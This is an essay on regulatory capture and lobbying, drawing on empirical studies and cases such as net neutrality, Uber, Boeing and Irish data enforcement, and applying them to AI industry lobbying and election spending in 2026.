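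Companies can change what a law means after it has passed, without lobbying anyone. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls this legal endogeneity and traces it through American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work in such general terms that employers cannot be sure what it requires. Their lawyers and personnel managers respond with visible measures such as written policies and grievance procedures. As other employers copy these measures, they start to look like what any responsible company does. When an employee sues, the company offers its grievance procedure as a defence. After hearing this defence many times, judges begin to accept the procedure as compliance, even if it has changed little in the workplace.

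AI law could easily go the same way. The Commons business committee recommends a general duty to prevent harm. Because the duty is general, it would not go out of date, but it is also vague, and the obvious place for a court to look for what it requires is the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees already thought that announcements like Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more capable models, were setting the agenda for regulation.

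That need not be bad, because some frameworks may work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book *Working Law*, points out that the book leaves open when such structures are effective and when they are only symbolic. A judge who asked for evidence that a framework had prevented harm would avoid much of the problem.

### When influence counts as capture

Companies often influence policy for the better. If a developer persuades an agency to drop a safety test that measures nothing, the developer saves money and the public loses nothing. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore want anyone who alleges capture to set out a view of the public interest that others could challenge, and to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They also want the accuser to show that the industry intended the change and did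 enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Many well-known accusations of capture fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new railway commission, because it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that Olney expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited the existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence that the stations were behind the decision, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported it.

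A rule can also favour large firms and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010 as Peltzman's examples. Both aimed at safety and imposed costs that big companies could bear more easily than small ones.

Carpenter and Moss concede that their test will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public. It would also exclude most of what Edelman describes, since employers can weaken a law without meaning to. The test suits historians, who can wait for the archives, but a legislature designing an AI agency cannot wait and has good reason to guard against unproven capture.

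Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a set of safety rules brings benefits worth $100 million a year and costs $40 million. If industry influence destroys $30 million of those benefits, the public is still $30 million better off than with no rules, and the capture is weak. If it destroys $70 million, the public loses $10 million a year and the capture is strong. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so the usual response to capture should be to repair the rules rather than deregulate.

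Capture counts as weak when regulation is still worth more than it costs. That test is sensible for most industries but less reassuring to anyone who thinks a regulator of superintelligence must never fail. An agency that refused licences to nine dangerous systems and licensed a tenth as a favour to its developer would be only weakly captured, provided the nine refusals were worth more than the agency cost.

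Stigler worried about industries that obtain regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem today is corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. If corrosive capture is strong, the remedy is to replace the rules, since deregulation would give the industry more of what it sought.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared something like this in AI: weak rules, exemptions for particular companies, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that libertarian critics stress. One of them said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the expense already keeps rivals out. That is a fair point about building a frontier model from scratch. But a small company can adapt an open-weight model, whose trained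 parameters anyone can download and run, and heavy compliance costs could put that company out of business.

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. They would have struggled to agree on a test for capture, since between them they named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

Interviews can uncover private dinners and meetings that leave no public record, but they cannot show how far lobbying changed policy. That would require comparing votes or rules with and without the lobbying. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and donations in four, which shows that more people thought of agenda-setting as important after the interviewer had shown them a list of mechanisms, not that it works better. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working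 for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before the United States had any general-purpose AI rules to enforce, so the experts were mostly describing attempts whose results they could not yet know.

### Safeguards

An agency that depends on an industry for information can build its own expertise. Moss and Carpenter point to American food, drug and disease-control agencies, whose scientific competence has helped them stay more independent of industry than the firearms bureau is of gun dealers. McCarty recommends giving specialists careers that do not involve working for the regulated companies. Wei and colleagues want more money for government testing and for public computing facilities, which would let academics study large models without a company's help. AISI shows that a government can hire such specialists, although it still relies on developers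 for access.

Splitting authority among several regulators forces a company to win over all of them. But it also splits their expertise, which makes things worse if the main problem is that regulators know too little. With a budget as small as CAISI's, splitting authority would probably do more harm than good.

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Lobbyists would hear of the rule anyway, so the requirement mainly helps journalists, watchdogs and consumer groups. Some governments also fund bodies to speak for consumers, which directly addresses Olson's problem. But comment periods begin only once a draft exists, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that the stage before then may matter most, because the early framing determines what the law looks like.

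Courts can strike down a rule that lacks evidence or logic, and judges with lifetime tenure are harder to influence than officials. But they act only after the decision, and only if someone with the right to sue does so. They help little when an agency has done nothing, which is what most interviewees feared. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz suggest that the White House office that weighs the costs and benefits of new rules should also review failures to regulate.

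Press coverage can overcome opposition from a well-organised industry. After the national media reported on the contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 despite vehement opposition from chemical companies. Mine inspectors also become more aggressive after a well-publicised disaster. This safeguard works only if there is a visible accident and enough time left to act on it.

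Longer bans on former officials taking industry jobs would slow the revolving door, but they could also deter the experts governments most need. Most interviewees doubted that disclosing meetings and gifts would be enough to curb the industry's influence, and many thought that nothing aimed specifically at cultural capture would work. Kwak is more hopeful, and proposes hiring regulators from more varied backgrounds and giving some of them the job of devil's advocate. In an agency that licensed frontier models, a devil's advocate would argue for refusing the licence.

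## How much has lobbying changed policy in technology and other industries?

Companies and other groups spent $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year lobbying the US federal government in the decade to 2019, according to *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019). Political action committees, the funds through which companies and unions give to campaigns, donated only $200 million to $250 million a year to candidates. Lobbying on this scale probably affects policy, but economists and political scientists have struggled to measure how much.

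### Does the richer side win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked 98 issues at random from those on which groups were lobbying in Washington and followed each for four years. About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. On issues with opposing sides, the side that spent more on lobbying got the outcome it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so 47% of the time.

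Telephone companies lobbied to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced to pay for the Spanish-American War. They failed despite having plenty of money, a former White House counsel as a lobbyist, the support of dozens of consumer groups and no organised opponents. The House passed their bill in 2000 with two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut had gone.

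These results arise partly because rich and poor groups often lobby together, so they win or lose together, and partly because a strong campaign provokes a strong response. The study also used existing policy as its baseline, and decades of lobbying may have produced that policy. A company with favourable rules only has to keep them, which is much easier than changing them. Frontier AI developers in the United States are in that position, since they face few federal rules and benefit whenever Congress does nothing.

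The main weakness of the comparison is its small sample of 64 contested issues. Chance alone could easily move the richer side's success rate by six percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest effect of money. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the original winners are still winning.

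### Small effects that pay for themselves

Even a modest effect on policy may be enough for a company. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) examined 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which only 45 became law. Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another, so Kang used the wording to trace each policy across bills.

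Kang then estimated a model in which four lobbies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewables) each decide how much to spend for or against a policy. A lobby with no rivals would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a lobby that cared about it, so that change would be worth more than $6 million, over twice the minimum spending required. Kang put the average return on lobbying at between 137% and 152%, even though rival lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of each other's direct effects.

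The returns on lobbying are less certain than its small effect on policy. Lobbying reports list a group's total spending but not its spending on each policy. Kang therefore assumed that groups keep spending on a policy until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If the first dollars achieve more than the last ones, that assumption nearly guarantees a profit on average. The estimates also come from one industry in one two-year Congress.

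Companies behave as if access were worth paying for. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year each. The fall was immediate and lasting. The study compared them with lobbyists whose former employers, in the same party and chamber, were still serving.

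The lobbyists knew just as much about legislation after the senator left, so clients must have been paying for the connection. The fall in what clients paid was also larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee. But the Senate result rests on only 88 affected lobbyists, and payments don't show what clients got in return, since clients might overestimate what a connection can do. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) pointed out that research had yet to account for what insiders' expertise achieves when agencies make policy, which is where most lobbying takes place.

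### Comments and final rules

The evidence that business influences policy is stronger for the detailed rules that agencies write, because researchers can compare the changes requested in each comment on a draft with the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as companies made up a larger share of the commenters. The study did not measure whether the changes were good, and companies may simply have sent better information.

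A similar pattern appears later, when the White House budget office reviews a rule before the agency issues it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a study of more than 1,500 regulations, found that a rule was more likely to change during this review if only business groups had lobbied the office. It found no such effect when only public interest groups had lobbied.

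Newer studies use computers to read far more comments. Carpenter (2022) analysed over 260,000 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more successful in changing the rules, apparently because they could afford better legal and technical work. Investors seem to value that work. *Lobbying with Lawyers* measured how bank shares moved during the day when the Federal Reserve announced rules, and found that banks which had commented did better than those which had not, by about $7 billion in total. Commenting may not explain the whole difference, because banks that comment may differ from other banks in ways that also affect their shares.

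The results for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, are less consistent. Ban and You found in 2019 that the commission was more likely to cite organisations that put more resources into lobbying, but Rashin found in 2020 that an organisation's resources made no apparent difference to whether it secured a change.

The largest study of SEC rules helps to explain the disagreement. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker used a language model to code more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024 (*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Companies agreed with the SEC's draft 64% of the time and small investors 39% of the time. When the researchers compared answers to the same question, companies were still about eight percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft.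 That gap fell to about one point for proposals that the SEC later adopted.

Companies therefore had much of their advantage before anyone could comment. Companies that had met SEC officials agreed with the drafts more often, and meetings accompanied 15% of company responses but 1% of small investors' responses. Small investors did best when the commission abandoned a proposal, so their letters may work as a veto. The researchers stress that agreement does not prove influence, since the commission might have reached the same view on its own.

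### Do governments ignore average citizens?

In the most famous study in this field, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed American policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how closely policy followed the views of middle-income people, affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and organised interest groups. The estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for middle-income people. Several journalists concluded from this that America was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not.

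Bashir (2015) showed that the figure of 0.03 is unreliable. Middle-income and affluent Americans want much the same things, so it is hard to tell which group's views influence policy. Even after Gilens and Page had corrected for survey error, the correlation between the two groups' views was 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which middle-income people had a real effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The method still estimated their effect as practically zero in more than a fifth of the trials. When the two groups disagreed in the real data, policy matched the preferences of middle-income people about as often as those of the affluent. When at least 80% of the affluent wanted a change, it happened only 52% of the time, compared with 47% when at least 80% of middle-income people wanted one.

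Bashir's criticism largely does not affect the finding about interest groups. But the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines American policy.

### Why cause is hard to show

Companies choose which rules to lobby on, which can make lobbying look either stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose an industry has 100 favourable rules. Eighty have a 90% chance of surviving the year, so the industry ignores them. The other 20 are under attack and would have a 30% chance of surviving, which lobbying raises to 50%. Lobbying therefore saves four rules, but a researcher who compares the two groups will find that 90% of rules survive without lobbying and 50% survive with it, so lobbying will appear harmful.

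Studies can overstate lobbying's influence if groups lobby mainly where they expect to win. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at agencies, suggests that groups decide whether to mobilise supporters partly by their chances of success. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* also raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose", publishing a stricter draft than they want so that they can appear to give way. The final rule would then move towards the industry's position even though the industry had changed no one's mind.

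The study of senators' departures avoids some of this because lobbyists do not decide when the senators they used to work for retire or lose an election. Researchers have few events of that kind for studying policy itself.

Some influence on policy cannot be measured. As Bombardini and Trebbi point out, a company that wants to keep a subsidy or stop a safety rule succeeds when the law stays the same. Kang's data include policies that died in committee, as more than 70% did, but only if they were written into a bill. Kang acknowledges that lobbying may also affect which policies Congress discusses, and that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups might keep some off the agenda. If a legislator never drafts an AI licensing bill because it seems hopeless, no dataset will record that decision.

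Because of these gaps, the full effect of lobbying may be larger than the small effect measured, but the gaps are not evidence of a large hidden effect. Bombardini and Trebbi consider it unsettled whether lobbying on balance helps or harms the public.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries can show how influence worked in a particular case, though such cases are hardly typical, since people investigate scandals.

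Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The big American broadband companies wanted to get rid of the rules, and in 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of which were fake, according to a 2021 report by the New York Attorney General.

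The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments. Its organisers wanted to give the commission "cover" for repealing net neutrality. They hired marketing firms to sign up supporters, but most firms invented people's consent and submitted comments in their names. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, though the organisers ignored warning signs. A 19-year-old student also used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

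The commission voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. The fake comments probably had little effect on the vote, because the chairman had announced his plan before the comment period began, and the commission said it did not decide by counting comments. But they made the real ones hard to pick out. When Ryan Singel of Stanford University isolated about 800,000 comments with original wording, he found 99.7% opposed the repeal.

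Three of the marketing firms later paid more than $4 million in penalties. The industry suffered a more serious setback in 2019, when a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but refused to let the commission bar states from making their own rules. California's net neutrality law then survived the industry's legal challenge. The commission restored the federal rules in 2024, but another appeals court struck them down in January 2025, relying on the *Loper Bright* decision. The industry kept its national victory because of a change in the law on agency powers, which fake comments could not have brought about.

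### The Uber files

In 2022, Uber's former chief lobbyist for Europe, Mark MacGann, leaked more than 124,000 company documents from 2013 to 2017 to the *Guardian*, which shared them with other news organisations. Uber wanted to run a taxi service without following taxi law. It often launched first and lobbied for legal changes afterwards. When officials raided its offices, staff used a "kill switch" at least 12 times to cut off access to the company's data.

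Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, was an ally of Uber. Uber suspended UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, in July 2015. The government later cut the training required for a private-hire licence from 250 hours to seven. Macron has defended his support for Uber by saying it created jobs, and he may well have believed from the start that it would. The documents show that Uber had privileged access and got a favourable result, but not what Macron would have done without the lobbying.

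Courts reversed some of Uber's gains. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Uber was a transport service, not just an app, so national governments could regulate it as one. France's highest court treated an Uber driver as an employee in 2020, and Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. An EU directive of 2024 makes it easier for people who work through such platforms to claim employment rights, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. By then Uber was established in most of the cities where it had once operated illegally, so it kept its head start even though the courts had changed its costs.

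### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Boeing chose and paid the employees who acted for the agency.

Boeing wanted the Federal Aviation Administration to treat the 737 MAX as a version of the older 737, so that pilots could switch to it without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and to accept a short computer course in place of the simulator.

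A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not report it. Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress granted it in October 2018. About three weeks later a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

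Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States. The FAA made simulator training compulsory, and in December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge, most of it as compensation to airlines. But the FAA still delegates some of its work to Boeing, and in September 2025 it again allowed the company to issue some of the final safety certificates for the 737 MAX.

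Boeing's case is the closest of the four to the present arrangements for frontier AI, under which developers run most of the tests on their own models. Lobbying played some part in the failure, but the agency's dependence on Boeing's engineers, which would have existed even without Boeing's lobbying, was probably more important.

### Irish enforcement of EU data law

Under the EU's data protection law, a company that operates in several member states answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, which depends on such companies for jobs and a large share of its corporate tax.

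Meta argued that it could show personalised advertisements on Facebook and Instagram without asking users for consent, because the advertisements were part of its contract with them. The privacy group noyb complained on the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. More than three years later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued a draft decision that accepted Meta's argument and proposed fining the company at most €36 million for not explaining the arrangement clearly.

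Regulators in other member states objected. The European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled the Irish commission, which then fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 and ordered it to find another legal basis. Even this larger fine was little more than a day of Meta's worldwide revenue, and by then the company had relied on the contract argument for more than four years. Later in 2023, the Irish commission wanted to impose no fine on Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the board intervened again and the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion.

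It is hard to say how much of this was capture. The commission was short of staff in its early years, the law was new, and a regulator may sincerely prefer to negotiate. Critics point out that the commission met with Facebook before the law took effect, and that in 2025 the Irish government chose Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist, as one of the three commissioners. Neither fact shows that Meta caused the lenient draft. The remedy did not depend on settling this question, because regulators with less at stake in Meta's presence could outvote the Irish one. The main remaining weakness was delay, so the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases in late 2025.

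### When money matters most

Money seems to be most effective on technical questions that few people follow. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances and found that regulated companies submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Courts made the imbalance worse, because an agency that ignores a detailed objection risks losing the rule in court. It therefore has to give most of its attention to whoever can afford to write such objections.

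*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 1,444 interest group comments on 40 rules and found that Congress's involvement limited the groups' influence, but the president's did not.

Organised opponents also affect the outcome, even when they have less money. American banks have tried for decades to stop credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, from expanding. The banks have far more money, many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district, but they have mostly lost because credit unions are popular and the credit unions' own regulator takes their side. One banking lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that his group had given up on persuading the public and tried newspaper editors instead, but that this failed too "because no one wants to tax mom and pop".

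A single AI law can raise both kinds of question. Voters can understand a proposal to ban superintelligence, and organised groups will fight over it, so money alone is unlikely to settle the matter. If Congress passed a ban, an agency would then have to decide which tests show that a model falls under it, how often to run them and how much error to allow. Few voters would follow that proceeding, and the developers would probably send most of the detailed comments.

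## What has the AI industry's political spending achieved?

AI companies and their investors try to influence American policy mainly by lobbying legislators and officials and by spending on elections. In 2026 they spent far more on elections than on lobbying, and the election spending had mostly poor results. Several AI laws became weaker after companies objected, but it is hard to show that the objections were the reason.

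### How much the industry spends

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI, but even if all its spending is counted, the four companies were spending at a rate of about $54 million a year, less than 2% of the total that all groups spent each year in the decade to 2019.

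Election spending is much larger. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the November midterms. The money went to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors and to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

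Much of this money was never spent on a race. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some of the rest probably paid for the nonprofits' own campaigns, and some was still unspent after the election.

These sums are small for the industry, which could afford to spend ten times as much on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, at more than $100 billion already in 2026. At $100 billion a year, the industry would take in $180 million in about 16 hours, and enough to cover the four companies' lobbying for a quarter in a little over an hour.

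### A divided industry

The biggest spender, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would preempt, or override, stronger state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics.

The main rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and has fought preemption. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026).

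The figures below come from the tracker's page on Leading the Future and from Citation Needed's *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million, to the nonprofit); Anthropic employees ($3.2 million, to the super PACs) |
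| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Anthropic stipulated that its $20 million not be used to influence federal elections. The condition has limited effect because a group that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but it does not publish a list of donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objected that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly named donor.

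Leading the Future's finances fit Olson's theory well. One investment firm with stakes in many AI companies supplied about 60% of the money, while smaller companies that would benefit just as much from lighter rules gave little or nothing. The theory predicts the opposition less well. Most of the public stayed unorganised, but some of the industry's employees paid for a campaign against it. In July a group of OpenAI staff said they would pool more than $200,000 for another pro-regulation super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

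Anthropic's critics suspect, as Stigler would have, that the company supports regulation because regulation would help its business. But the main frontier AI laws exempt small developers, so they are a poor way to keep out newcomers. The laws could still hurt large rivals that have invested less in safety. Anthropic may both believe in the rules and expect to profit from them.

The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto denied opposing state laws in principle, and Carson accepted that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The networks disagree mainly about how much Congress should have to enact before overriding state laws.

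Leading the Future lost some of its donors during 2026. It had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the couple had no plans to give the second half and that he felt terrible about the distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway later said that Conway regretted giving, and the lead super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Frontier developers compete fiercely for researchers, so staff who object to a donation have some power over the executive who makes it.

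### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC. It attacked candidates who favoured strict regulation and supported industry-friendly candidates in both parties.

Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake took the credit. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2025 Congress passed the crypto industry's bill on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

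Fairshake probably did not cause Brown's defeat. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year while Brown lost by fewer than four, so the presidential race may have been enough to unseat him. The stablecoin law also had the support of a president who had campaigned as a friend of the crypto industry. But legislators who believed, even mistakenly, that Fairshake had ended Brown's career had a reason to avoid becoming its next target.

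In 2026 Brown ran again and won, although the industry spent $64 million on the race. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of Fairshake's power over Congress came from fear and that legislators now have less to fear.

Fairshake's spokesman defended its record by saying that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive ones. If its money had made no difference and each competitive race had been a coin toss, Fairshake would still have expected to win 83 of those 92 races, or 90%. Its success rate is therefore almost no evidence of the money's effect.

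Spending on safe seats can still make sense. A legislator who would have won anyway knows who paid for the advertisements and may be more willing to meet with the funders. This influence would not appear in election results.

Reports on the midterms often combine the AI and cryptocurrency industries' political money, partly because Andreessen Horowitz funds both networks. The widely reported total of $250 million consists of about $170 million from cryptocurrency groups and $79 million from AI groups.

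### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, helped write the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. When he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, he was the main candidate that Leading the Future opposed and the main one that Public First supported. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. That is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

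Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also supports AI regulation. If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, it failed. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and he said in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues" from either company. He has since called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

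The spending against Bores may not have caused his defeat either. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an obvious interest in that account, and Public First's $13.2 million could explain the rise just as well.

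The spending may also have been meant to influence other politicians. A commentator in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on national AI law, and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist who runs a technology trade group, gave Rogelberg the same explanation. But the message was mixed, because a legislator watching the race could conclude that writing a strong AI law brings either $8 million of attacks or $13 million of support.

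Some legislators were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He won his state Senate race in June after campaigning against AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### The November results

Both networks had strong records before the general election, mostly because they backed candidates who were likely to win, as Fairshake did. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and one had lost. Every candidate whom Public First supported had won except Bores.

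The industry then avoided most of the close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. One campaign finance researcher told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. Some of the industry's advertisements avoided the subject of AI. In Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

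Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive seat, in South Carolina, where its affiliates put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. AI and cryptocurrency groups had spent roughly $75 million on the losing side in nine of them. But nearly all of that was cryptocurrency money, most of it spent in Ohio. AI groups spent only $7 million to $8 million, including about $1 million from Public First, which had supported a losing Republican in Alabama.

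These defeats are only weak evidence that the money was useless. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans that either AI network supported in close races lost. A national swing against Republicans would have produced much the same results even if no AI company had spent anything, although Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

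The election results show that a politician can oppose the industry and win. In October, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan called for a ban on superintelligent AI. He won a Senate seat in November, although a conservative AI group spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

Hashim and Irwin go too far in concluding that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation and that no amount of money can overcome this. Public hostility was strongest towards data centres, which people can see and blame for their electricity bills. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey from earlier in the year, cited by Rogelberg, even after rising faster than any other issue. The industry faces much less opposition on technical questions, such as how often a developer must test a model.

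### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues made the largest attempt to catalogue the industry's influence on policy in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They drew on earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

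The most common kind was "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to "red tape". The second most common was avoidance of the law, which covers both violations and contentious interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

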